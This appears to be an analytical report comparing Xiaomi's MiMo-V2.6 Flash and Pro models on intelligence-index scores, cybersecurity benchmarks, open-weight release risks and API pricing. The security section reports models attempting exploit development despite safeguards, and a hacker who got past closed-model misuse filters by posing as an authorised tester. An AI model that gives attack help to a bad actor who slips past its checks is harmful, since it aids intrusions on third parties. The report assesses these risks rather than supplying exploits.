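Pro scored 46 in September 2026 and ranked first among 114 open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* page. The group's median was 18. 新智元 lists the leading closed models at the time as Claude Fable 5.1 (53), GPT-6 Astra (52.8) and Claude Opus 5 (50.7). Franzen adds Grok 4.7 (46, tied with Pro) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (41).

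Flash's score is less certain. A blog post by 17802032796 gives about 37.9 for Flash and about 21.6 for V2.5-Pro, but the post is wrong about Flash's origin, and Artificial Analysis does not confirm the Flash figure on its page for Pro. The V2.5-Pro figure does fit 新智元's statement that the index score doubled from one Pro generation to the next. The 37.9 is best treated as provisional until Artificial Analysis's own figure for Flash is available.

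If it is right, Pro leads Flash by about eight points, and Flash's score is 82% of Pro's. Only Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a similar ratio in Xiaomi's table.

### Why the gap looks wider on the index

An eight-point gap on the index isn't directly comparable with a four-point gap on DeepSWE because the scales differ, but Flash's improvement over V2.5-Pro can be measured as a share of V2.6-Pro's. Xiaomi gives scores for all three models on nine of the 11 tests, and on those Flash achieves between 78% and 98% of V2.6-Pro's improvement. On the index, V2.5-Pro scores 21.6, Flash 37.9 and V2.6-Pro 46, so Flash achieves only 67%. Flash therefore seems to fall further behind on the index, assuming the blog post's figures are correct.

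The most likely reason is that the index tests different abilities. The September version had ten parts:

- **Office work:** AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf. AA-Briefcase simulates projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. GDP.pdf tests reasoning about professional documents.
- **Programming:** Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode, which covers scientific code.
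- **Science and general ability:** CritPt for physics, Humanity's Last Exam for hard academic questions, AA-Omniscience for factual knowledge and AA-LCR for reasoning about long texts.

Only three of these ten parts, GDPval-AA, AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0, have counterparts in Xiaomi's table. If all ten counted equally and Xiaomi's gaps held for AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench 4.0, the other eight would need an average gap of about 9.3 points to produce the total gap of 8.1. The real weights weren't equal, so this is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that Pro's advantage lies mainly in areas that Xiaomi's table leaves out.

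Pro may do better on questions that test knowledge, because a model stores facts in its parameters and Pro has far more of them. An agent working on software can make up for missing knowledge by reading files and running tests, which isn't possible when a model has to answer a factual question from memory. Pro might also do better on long documents, but there are no separate long-document results for either model.

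The gap may also be wider on private tests. When a benchmark's questions are public, a company can train its models on similar tasks, deliberately or not, and the smaller model may then catch up on that kind of work. This is less likely when the questions are private, though Flash could still do well on a private test that resembles its training.

Flash's scores on each part of the index would help to separate these explanations. A wide gap between the two models on AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam, but a narrow one on AutomationBench-AA, would suggest a difference in knowledge. A wide gap on the private office tests would suggest that Xiaomi's training tasks explain much of the near-tie in its own table.

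### Knowledge and hallucination

AA-Omniscience measures how many questions a model answers correctly and how often it hallucinates. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

Suppose a large model answers 45 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines to answer 25. Its accuracy is 45%, and its hallucination rate is 55%, because it gave wrong answers to 30 of the 55 questions it didn't answer correctly. A smaller model gets 40 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 50. Its accuracy is lower, at 40%, but its hallucination rate is 17% (10 out of 60). The test's combined score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the smaller model scores 30 and the larger one 15.

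There is no confirmed accuracy or hallucination rate for Flash. Its size suggests that it stores fewer facts than Pro, but as the example shows, this doesn't determine how often it hallucinates. That depends heavily on whether it was trained to express uncertainty.

Xiaomi's RL may not have helped with this. Under pass-or-fail rewards, a wrong solution and an admission of failure both earn 0, so guessing carries no extra penalty. The tasks were mostly practical, so the effect on factual questions is hard to predict. Someone who wants Flash to answer from memory should test it on questions with known answers, including some it ought to decline. Giving it documents to consult would make it rely less on memory.

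### What changed in version 5

Artificial Analysis changed the index several times in 2026, so a score is meaningful only with its version number. In early September, it added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models had no room left to improve (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also gave more weight to tests with hidden questions or answers, to make the index harder to game. Pro's score of 46 came from version 4.3.2, later that month.

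Version 5 was a much larger change. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced it on 27 October, 60% of the index rested on private test sets or hidden answers. The new weights are:

| Area | Tests and weights in version 5 |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work, 25% | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding, 25% | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science, 25% | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 hard subset 10% |
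| General, 25% | AA-Omniscience v1.1 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The index no longer includes GDPval-AA, SciCode or AA-LCR. Terminal-Bench-Science adds 70 research tasks that a model carries out in a terminal. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucination on it counts for 5%.

FrontierCode 2.0 has the most weight in coding. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, describes it as 132 tasks from real open-source projects. It tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, so the code must work, fit the project and stay within the request. A change that fails any essential check scores zero for that task. Xiaomi's graders rewarded similar qualities in training, which could help Flash on this benchmark, but no published result confirms this.

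Open-weight models did much worse on the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. The best models with weights already available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. Xiaomi had released both MiMo models a month earlier, so if the new version included them, neither can have scored above 32. Pro would then have fallen at least 14 points from its September score, while GPT-6 Astra rose by about four.

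Neither model changed between the two versions of the index. The new version has higher standards and tests more of what Pro does less well, so comparing scores across versions can be badly misleading. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on version 5, the same as MiMo-V2.6-Pro on version 4.3.2, but the Kimi result is much stronger.

Artificial Analysis says that the gap between the best open model and the overall leader widened from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although its weights were not yet available. The best model that people could already download was 26 points behind the leader.

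### Where Flash ranks now

Despite its name, Flash is small only compared with Pro and other very large models. With 310 billion parameters, it falls in Artificial Analysis's "large" class, as Pro does. The firm's "small" class runs from 4 to 40 billion parameters, and its "medium" class ends at 150 billion.

Flash's exact rank on version 5 is unconfirmed, but the published scores limit how high it can be. It can't rank above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a direct rival with downloadable weights, and it must rank below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smallest current model, which 杨 lists at 36. This assumes that the firm tested Flash for the new version.

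Other independent rankings mostly concern Pro. 快科技's *小米MiMo-V2.6-Pro上线仅三周* (2026) reports results that Xiaomi announced in mid-October. Pro scored 45% on FrontierCode 1.1, the best result for an open-weight model at the time. It also came first among open models in Agent Arena, which uses real users' sessions with agents, and second in AA-3D, a test of interactive 3D work. Outside firms ran these tests, but Xiaomi chose which results to announce.

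Pro's 45% on the earlier version of FrontierCode is a poor guide to how it would do on version 2.0, where the best released open-weight model scored only 28%.

新智元 reports that "MiMo V2.6" came second among open models and fourth overall for websites in Design Arena, where people compare models' designs. The result appears in a description of Pro, so it probably isn't Flash's. Flash nearly tied with Pro in Xiaomi's visual tests, so it could plausibly do well in Design Arena, but human judges may notice differences that Xiaomi's grading misses.

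Pro generated 140 million output tokens while completing the September index, the same as the median for its class, but there is no matching figure for Flash. In Xiaomi's training runs, both models tended to use more tokens as their scores rose, so Flash may have used more tokens than Pro to reach some of its scores. If so, its lower price per token would overstate the saving on each task.

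## Cybersecurity ability and openly available weights

Flash and Pro differ more in cybersecurity than in any other field Xiaomi tested. Flash matches Pro at reproducing known software flaws when the task takes the form Xiaomi trained on, but it scores a third to a half as high as Pro on tests of turning a flaw into a working attack.

A model reproduces a flaw by making the program fail in the way a report describes. Software maintainers need this skill too, because it's hard to confirm a repair without first seeing the failure. A model exploits a flaw by using the failure to gain something an outsider shouldn't have, such as private data or control of the machine. Many flaws can crash a program without giving anyone control of it.

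### The scores

*MiMo-V2.6* gives results for five security benchmarks, all on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Flash | Pro | V2.5-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproducing flaws in real software | 95.1 | 94.0 | 40.0 | – | – | – |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | Xiaomi's own security tasks | 77.2 | 80.2 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
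| SEC Bench Pro | Reproducing complex flaws from bug reports | 47.5 | 66.3 | 17.7 | – | 79.1 | – |
| ExploitBench | Progress through the stages of an attack | 25.3 | 47.9 | 16.6 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym | Developing an attack from a flaw | 6.0 | 17.8 | 0.2 | 22.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |

Flash beats Pro on only one benchmark in Xiaomi's results, CyberGym, and its 1.1-point lead there could be chance. Pro leads by 18.8 points on SEC Bench Pro and 22.6 on ExploitBench, but by at most 6.1 on any test outside security. Pro's lead on ExploitGym is smaller in points, but Flash's score is only 34% of Pro's.

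Pro comes within five points of Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym, while Flash scores about a quarter as high as Opus 5. The closed models might have scored higher without their safeguards, since a refused task counts as a failure. Xiaomi doesn't say whether refusals affected the closed models' results.

V2.5-Pro's zero on MiMo Cyber Bench looks odd, because the same model scored 40.0 on CyberGym and the far smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 5.7 on a reduced version of Xiaomi's benchmark. A technical fault or the model refusing every task could produce a zero, so the jump from 0.0 to 77.2 is a poor measure of how much the models improved.

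### Partial credit on ExploitBench

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. According to TechInformed, it grades 16 steps of progress, the last of which is the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. Flash's score of 25.3 therefore doesn't mean that it completed a quarter of the attacks.

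UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32% through partial progress alone. It didn't reach the last step on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models reached it on 20 tasks on average. Flash's lower score could therefore also include no complete attacks. Xiaomi hasn't published the number of complete attacks for Flash or Pro.

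The Decoder reports that the institutes' averages were 76.2 for the leading US models, 32.2 for Kimi K3 and 24.4 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. Xiaomi's figures for closed models range from 70.0 to 78.5, so the two sets of tests may be roughly comparable. If they are, Flash is about level with GLM-5.2, and Pro is well ahead of Kimi K3. But the harnesses and token limits may have differed.

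### Xiaomi's corrected CyberGym

Xiaomi changed CyberGym before using it. The original benchmark accepts an answer if it crashes the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one. Xiaomi points out that an incomplete repair makes this test reject correct answers, and that unrelated changes between the two versions can also change the result. Xiaomi also found some task descriptions too vague and others wrong.

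It replaces this with the method it uses in training. Each task states the type of flaw and the function where the program must fail, and a simple checker compares the result with the original crash report.

Xiaomi doesn't say in its technical report how many CyberGym tasks it corrected. In training, Xiaomi also gives the model a compiled copy of the program, which the original CyberGym withholds, and it's unclear whether the corrected benchmark includes one. Flash's 95.1 therefore can't be compared with other companies' CyberGym scores. For example, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* announces a security model that beats Mythos, Gemini and GPT on CyberGym, but Xiaomi's result doesn't show whether Flash would beat that model.

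Flash and Pro were tested on the same version of CyberGym, so their scores can be compared. But the correction also made the benchmark more like the training tasks, and Xiaomi doesn't say whether it excluded the benchmark's vulnerabilities from the training data. If some of them were in the training data, the scores would overstate how well either model handles unfamiliar vulnerabilities.

### Why Pro's lead varies so much

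Practice during training may have let Flash catch up with Pro at reproducing security flaws, while exploiting them still depended more on the larger model's abilities. Security made up 4% of the RL tasks, or about 1,900 tasks and 30,000 attempts per model if none repeated. The security training that Xiaomi describes consists of reproducing flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a public project that automatically tests open-source software.

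Training also improved the cybersecurity performance of Xiaomi's 9B research model. Its score on the reduced version of MiMo Cyber Bench, which tests reproduction, rose from 5.7 to 31.3 after distillation and to 47.0 after RL.

SEC Bench Pro fits this explanation less well, because it also tests reproduction and Pro leads by almost 19 points. The software flaws it uses are complex, and the model works from a bug report, which may be less precise than the descriptions Xiaomi used in training. Flash may therefore match Pro only on flaws presented as they were in training. CyberGym also leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher, but this can't explain the small gap on MiMo Cyber Bench, where both models miss about a fifth of the points.

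The gap in exploitation could also come from small differences in reliability, which compound over the stages of an attack as they do over a series of coding tasks. If Pro got through each of ten stages 95% of the time and Flash 90%, Pro would complete the attack about 60% of the time and Flash about 35%.

Xiaomi could test the practice hypothesis by scoring the pre-RL versions of both models on all five benchmarks. If the hypothesis is right, Flash should have started well behind on CyberGym and caught up during training, while the gap on the exploitation tests stayed wide. Stage-by-stage results from ExploitBench would also help. If Flash fell behind gradually, that would suggest accumulating errors, but if it stopped abruptly at one stage, that would suggest a missing skill. Training Flash on exploitation to see whether it caught up would be the most direct test, but it would create the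 ability that worries critics of open release.

V2.6-Pro became much better at exploitation even without specific training in it. It is the same size as V2.5-Pro, but its ExploitBench score is almost three times as high. Xiaomi calls reproduction a foundation for developing attacks, and better coding probably also helped.

### What a download puts out of reach

On its own service, Xiaomi can filter requests to Flash, look for signs of misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model, as it did with V2.5 in October. Other companies that host Flash can do the same under their own rules, but neither they nor Xiaomi can monitor or recall a copy on someone else's computer.

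UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss of control as permanent. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after the model is downloaded, but anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. The MIT licence doesn't forbid any kind of security work, and a ban would be hard to enforce on private machines.

Flash is less capable at cyberattacks than Pro, but it is easier to run privately because it needs fewer GPUs. Pro's size is only modest protection against misuse, since an organised group could rent a large enough server.

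### Safeguards and outside tests

The V2.6 technical report has no section on misuse, refusals or risk assessment, and Xiaomi appears to have published no separate safety report for either model. The nearest equivalent is Xiaomi's 2025 *MiMo Model Safety Analysis Report*, which covers an earlier MiMo model. Xiaomi tested that model and unnamed rival models on 500 scenarios. MiMo gave unsafe answers 15.2% of the time, the lowest rate in the comparison. The highest was 25.5%.

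Xiaomi acknowledged that the models could not reliably recognise malicious intent in requests about security flaws. In one published example, every model gave usable help with a phishing campaign. In another, Xiaomi says first that MiMo recognised the malicious request and then that every model missed it, so the report is imprecise even about the older model. The report also covers only single requests, whereas Xiaomi trained V2.6 to work as an agent that runs commands for hours.

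It is unclear how much safety training V2.6 received. Xiaomi used a safety teacher for V2.5-Pro, but the published mix of RL tasks for V2.6 has no safety category. Xiaomi may have used a similar teacher in MOPD2, though its account of that stage doesn't mention one.

By early December 2026, no government institute or independent group appears to have published a test of either V2.6 model's hacking ability or refusals. Tests of similar models are the best available guide. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. AISI saw similar behavior from GLM-5.2 and from DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task but not in a way that delayed the testing. Without evidence that Flash has stronger safeguards, a company deploying it should assume that it will attempt most security tasks it receives.

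The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so even completing the attack wouldn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. Xiaomi's benchmarks include no test like this, and Flash's ability to carry an attack through a whole network is unknown.

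### The argument over release

Defenders have good reasons to want capable models. A maintainer with hundreds of bug reports could use Flash to check which ones are real and whether a fix works. Microsoft AI argues that finding flaws has become so cheap that occasional scans and slow repairs no longer protect anyone, and that defenders need strong security models of their own. Microsoft's model is not openly released, however, so its argument supports building such models, but not necessarily publishing their weights.

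Open weights also help defenders in other ways. A company can examine confidential code without sending it to a provider, adapt the model to its own software, and rely on a version that nobody can change or withdraw. Researchers who study how models work internally also need the weights, as AISI does for some of its safety research.

Supporters of open release can also point out that the safeguards on closed models often fail. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a hacker who claimed to be doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Legitimate and criminal security work can look identical without further context, so a filter strict enough to stop criminals would also obstruct professionals. But the provider of a hosted model can tighten its filters or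 close an account once it discovers the abuse, which isn't possible with a downloaded copy.

The main argument against release is that while only closed models have a dangerous ability, defenders have time to use them to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equivalent model without safeguards. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Many organisations also take a long time to install repairs, so a model that can only reproduce old, published flaws can still help an attacker.

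Low cost adds to the concern because it lets an attacker try many more targets. AISI calculated that a long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at list prices.

How much harm a release adds depends on what attackers could already download. GLM-5.2 had been available since June, and its ExploitBench score was close to Flash's. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. If Flash is at the same level, Xiaomi released it seven to ten months after comparable closed models, and it gave attackers little they didn't already have. Pro's score is nearly twice Flash's, so the case against releasing Pro is stronger.

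Other developers can train their own models on the flaw-reproduction tasks that Xiaomi published with the weights. These tasks raised the 9B model's score by half during RL. They concern known flaws, which limits the direct danger, but Pro's progress on ExploitBench suggests that such training may also strengthen a model's ability to attack. An assessment of the release should therefore cover the training tasks as well as the weights. The UK and US institutes could begin one without Xiaomi's permission because everything they need is public.

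## Price, speed and cost per finished task

Flash costs about a third as much as Pro per token, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Because some attempts fail, the cost per solved task is higher than the cost per attempt. An agent that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $0.20 per solved task.

### Xiaomi's price list

Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026), last updated on 18 November, gives these prices in dollars per million tokens:

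| | Flash | Pro | Pro-UltraSpeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.14 | 0.435 | 4.35 |
| Cached input | 0.0028 | 0.0036 | 0.036 |
| Output | 0.28 | 0.87 | 8.70 |
| New input, batch | 0.07 | 0.2175 | – |
| Cached input, batch | 0.0014 | 0.0018 | – |
| Output, batch | 0.14 | 0.435 | – |

Pro costs 3.1 times as much as Flash for new input and for output, but only 1.3 times as much for cached input, which the provider has already processed in an earlier request. Caching matters a lot for agents because the harness resends the task's whole history with every request, and most of that history hasn't changed.

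IT之家's *小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro 正式上线 WorkBuddy，支持 1M 超长上下文多智能体分工协作等* (2026) gives the discount on cached input as 99%. That is right for Pro, but Flash's discount is 98%. New input costs 50 times as much as cached input with Flash and 121 times as much with Pro.

The discount covers only the part of a request that matches the beginning of an earlier one. If a harness puts the current time at the top of its instructions, the match ends there, and the customer pays full price for almost the whole request. Xiaomi doesn't charge for storing input in the cache, but it describes this as a limited-time offer.

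Batch requests cost half as much and suit work that can wait, such as sorting 10,000 separate documents. They suit agents less well, because an agent needs the answer to one request before it can make the next.

The price list has no surcharge for long inputs, images, audio or video. If Xiaomi's service counts media tokens as the model does, an hour of audio costs about a third of a cent with Flash, and an hour of video, at two frames a second and 512 by 512 pixels, costs about $0.13. Web search costs an extra $5 per thousand searches outside China. Xiaomi also sells a subscription, the Token Plan, whose quota is separate from the pay-as-you-go balance.

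### The price cut before V2.6

Xiaomi kept V2.5's prices for V2.6, but it had set those prices only four months earlier. On 22 May, Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026) listed V2.5 at $0.40 for new input, $0.08 for cached input and $2.00 for output. All three prices doubled for inputs above 256,000 tokens.

On 27 May, Xiaomi cut its prices permanently and stopped charging more for long inputs. For V2.5, new input became 65% cheaper and output 86% cheaper. Xiaomi advertised reductions of up to 99%, which matches the drop in V2.5-Pro's price for long cached inputs from $0.40 to $0.0036.

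In the *MiMo-V2.5 Series Price Adjustment Announcement* (2026), Xiaomi attributes the new prices to better caching. Its servers store results in GPU memory, ordinary memory and solid-state drives, and move them between the three as needed. Once the software took full advantage of the sliding-window layers, it moved about a seventh as much data and could cache nearly five times as many tokens. Xiaomi publishes no accounts for the service, so it isn't clear whether the new prices cover its costs.

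### Was Flash the second-cheapest major model?

When V2.6 came out, Franzen judged Flash to be the second-cheapest major frontier model available through an API. List prices for some comparable models, in dollars per million tokens, broadly support this:

| Model | Company | Date of price | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | DeepSeek | August 2026 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Xiaomi | November 2026 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
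| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | October 2026 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | June 2026 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

The DeepSeek price comes from Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models. It is one cent per million output tokens lower than MiMo-V2.6-Flash's. The MiniMax price comes from *MiniMax M3.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and the Google price from LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* (2026). Gemini 3 Flash is an older model, and MiniMax released M3.1 Flash after Franzen's article.

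The claim was therefore plausible in September, if "major" excludes much smaller and weaker models. It is less useful for December because companies replace and reprice their small models every few months.

A ranking by token price also leaves out how many tokens each model needs. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an August article from DeepLearning.AI, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 cost $0.03 per task on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model with a similar score, cost $0.05 after a price cut. Both figures come from an older, nine-test version of the index, so they can't be compared directly with later figures for MiMo.

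### A worked agent session

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests while repairing a program. The requests average 60,000 input tokens, of which 95% are cached, and the model writes 50,000 tokens in all. At Xiaomi's prices, the session costs:

| | Tokens | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 5,700,000 | $0.0160 | $0.0205 |
| New input | 300,000 | $0.0420 | $0.1305 |
| Output | 50,000 | $0.0140 | $0.0435 |
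| Total | 6,050,000 | $0.0720 | $0.1945 |

Pro costs 2.7 times as much as Flash here. The ratio is below 3.1 because cached input, which makes up most of the tokens, costs almost the same for both models.

Caching affects the bill more than the choice of model does. Without it, the same session would cost $0.85 with Flash and $2.65 with Pro. If only 80% of the input were cached, Flash would cost $0.195, the same as Pro with 95% cached. A harness that caches poorly can therefore cancel out the whole saving from choosing Flash.

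At V2.5's prices before the May cut, the session would have cost $0.68. With Pro-UltraSpeed it would cost $1.95, or 27 times as much as with Flash. Fifteen web searches would add $0.075, slightly more than the cost of all the session's tokens with Flash.

### The break-even point

The cost per solved task is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. If the worked session were a typical DeepSWE task, on which Flash succeeds 67.9% of the time and Pro 71.9%, each solved task would cost:

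- Flash: $0.0720 ÷ 0.679 = $0.106
- Pro: $0.1945 ÷ 0.719 = $0.271

In practice, Flash may need more tokens than Pro for the same task. If it needs k times as many of every kind, it stays cheaper per solved task as long as:

k < (Pro's cost ÷ Flash's cost) × (Flash's success rate ÷ Pro's success rate)

With the session's costs, the limit is 2.70 × 0.944, or about 2.55. Without caching, Pro costs 3.11 times as much as Flash, which raises the limit to about 2.9.

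The limit is lower if Flash's extra tokens come from extra turns. Each turn makes the history longer, and the harness resends that history with every later request. If Flash took twice as many turns, it might make 200 requests averaging 120,000 input tokens. It would then read four times as much input in total, but only twice as much new input. The session would cost $0.178, and each solved task $0.261, barely less than with Pro. On these assumptions, Flash loses its cost advantage at just over twice as many turns. A harness that shortens old history would raise that limit, provided that it didn't invalidate the cache.

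These sums also treat checking as free. Automatic tests cost little, but a person's time can easily cost more than the tokens. If checking an attempt costs R dollars, the two models break even when:

(0.0720 + R) ÷ 0.679 = (0.1945 + R) ÷ 0.719

The solution is R = $2.01, or about two minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. If each check takes longer than that, Pro is cheaper per solved task in this example, because its higher success rate means fewer failed attempts to review.

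The formula assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which isn't true of tasks that Flash can never solve.

### Measured costs and times

Artificial Analysis measured Pro's cost at $0.13 per task on the September version of its Intelligence Index. For each test, the firm adds up the cost of input, cached input, reasoning and answers, then divides the total by the number of tasks. It then averages these per-task costs using each test's weight in the index. The average includes tasks the model failed.

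Pro is cheap by this measure. 新智元 notes that Grok 4.7, which had the same index score, cost $3.74 per task, almost 29 times as much. On the FrontierCode 1.1 coding test, Pro cost $0.18 per task, according to 快科技. It solved 45% of the tasks, so each solved task cost about $0.40.

Tasks became more expensive from V2.5-Pro to V2.6-Pro, even though token prices stayed the same. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives V2.5-Pro a score of 26 and a cost of $0.05 per task. V2.6-Pro scored 46 and cost 2.6 times as much. The two results come from slightly different versions of the index, which may explain part of the increase in cost. The rest probably comes from V2.6-Pro using more tokens. 新智元's claim that the same money now buys twice the intelligence is therefore true of tokens but not of finished tasks.

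In February, Xiaomi updated V2-Flash to reason more briefly (Xiaomi, *Model Release*, 2026). On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the average answer shrank from 26,984 tokens to 18,879, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.1%. At V2-Flash's output price of $0.30 per million tokens, the cost per correct answer dropped by about 27%.

V2.6-Flash has no confirmed cost per task, but its running time gives some indication. Artificial Analysis' *Xiaomi* page, which appears to use the newer version 5 of the index, lists 61.6 minutes per task for Flash and 36.1 for Pro. If both generated text at the same speed, Flash would have used about 1.7 times as many tokens as Pro, which is below the break-even point of 2.55.

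The true ratio may be lower, because Xiaomi seems to serve Flash more slowly. ModelIndex.ai measured Flash at 29 tokens a second on Xiaomi's service, while Artificial Analysis measured Pro at 51 in September. At those speeds, Flash in 61.6 minutes and Pro in 36.1 minutes would each generate between 105,000 and 111,000 tokens, so the slower service would account for nearly all of Flash's extra time.

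This suggests that Flash would have cost about 4 to 8 cents per task on the September index, compared with 13 cents for Pro. The estimate is rough because it combines measurements from different firms and dates, and speeds change. A Japanese version of the Artificial Analysis page lists 47.8 minutes per task for Flash and the same time for Pro as the English version. Franzen reported Pro's speed as 134 tokens a second, more than twice the 51 listed by Artificial Analysis.

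The same page gives Flash an index score of 27 and Pro 30. This three-point gap is much narrower than the eight points suggested by Flash's provisional September score. On these figures, Flash scores 10% lower than Pro and costs much less per task, but takes longer to finish.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "blended" price of $0.06 per million tokens for Flash and $0.18 for Pro. A mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output would produce both figures. The worked session has a much larger share of cached input, so its average price with Flash is $0.012 per million tokens. Using the blended price to budget for long agent sessions would overestimate the bill about fivefold.

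### Buying Flash from other companies

Flash's weights are open, so Xiaomi has to compete with other hosts that sell the model. ModelIndex.ai's *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* page listed eight hosts on 4 December. The last two columns of the table apply the page's prices and speeds to the worked session. The time covers only the model's work, not the time tools take to run.

| Host | Input | Output | Cached input | Tokens per second | Uptime | Session cost | Session time |
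|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Featherless | $0.063 | $0.20 | $0.013 | 563 | 96.9% | $0.10 | 4 min |
| Darkbloom | $0.10 | $0.28 | $0.003 | 30 | 100% | – | – |
| Xiaomi | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.003 | 29 | 100% | $0.07 | 32 min |
| Cohere | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.003 | 164 | 100% | $0.07 | 8 min |
| DeepInfra | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.003 | 123 | 92.4% | $0.07 | 8 min |
| Venice | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.003 | 65 | 82.5% | $0.07 | 14 min |
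| Makora | $0.15 | $0.35 | $0.01 | – | 100% | $0.12 | – |
| Tenstorrent | $0.165 | $0.33 | $0.004 | 89 | 100% | $0.09 | 13 min |

Featherless charges the least for new input and output, but the session costs over 40% more there than at Xiaomi because cached input is more than four times as expensive. For the same mix of input and output, Featherless is cheaper only when less than about 89% of the input is cached, so it suits single questions and one-off documents better than long agent sessions.

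Cohere charges the same as Xiaomi and would finish the session in a quarter of the time. Darkbloom charges less than Xiaomi for new input, but its 66,000-token context window is too small for a session whose requests average 60,000 tokens and keep growing. Darkbloom also takes 12.4 seconds to start each answer, which would add 20 minutes over 100 requests.

ModelIndex.ai measures speed with requests of about 10,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens. At Featherless's 563 tokens a second, 200 tokens arrive in about a third of a second. A host that saves up text and sends it in bursts could look faster than it is in such a short test, so the Featherless speed may not hold for long answers. ModelIndex.ai's waiting times, 0.7 to 2.2 seconds for most hosts, are far shorter than the 25 seconds that Artificial Analysis reports for Flash. Artificial Analysis times the first token of the answer, which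 comes after the model's reasoning.

The prices come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Xiaomi's entry matches its own price list, but other hosts' offers can change quickly. Featherless joined the listing on 25 November and cut its input price from $0.10 to $0.063 on 4 December. io.net and GMI Cloud left in November, and Tenstorrent disappeared for three days.

### Why the same model varies between hosts

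Requests in the same batch share the work of reading the weights from memory. Larger batches therefore cost the host less per token, but each user usually waits longer. Faster or additional GPUs shorten the wait but cost more.

Some hosts charge less for slower service. Doubleword charges $0.44 for input and $0.87 for output when it serves V2.5-Pro immediately, and half as much to customers who can wait up to 24 hours.

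A host that doesn't use the draft model would also be slower. Xiaomi said V2-Flash's built-in drafting layers made generation 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast.

Answer quality can also vary with numerical precision. Seven of the eight hosts list Flash as 8-bit, and Darkbloom lists it as 4-bit. This doesn't necessarily put Darkbloom at a disadvantage, because Xiaomi appears to have published most of the weights in 4-bit form, and converting them to 8 bits can't restore detail that the files don't contain. Lower precision in the KV cache could also affect long tasks, but the labels give little information about it.

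Hosts run different software too, and rounding differences can change which experts a token reaches. *MiMo-V2.6* explains that Xiaomi matched both the expert routing and the set of likely next tokens between training and generation. Outside hosts may handle either step differently. They can also choose other defaults for reasoning effort and answer length, or make mistakes when they convert the model's output into tool calls.

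Hosts may be serving different checkpoints. ModelIndex.ai links ordinary Flash to the "Flash-RL" files and lists a separate "MiMo-V2.6-Flash-MOPD" at $0.25 for input and $0.50 for output. The names suggest that only the more expensive model has been through MOPD2. If so, 65.7 is the right DeepSWE score for many hosted copies of Flash, and the break-even point in the worked session falls from 2.55 to 2.47.

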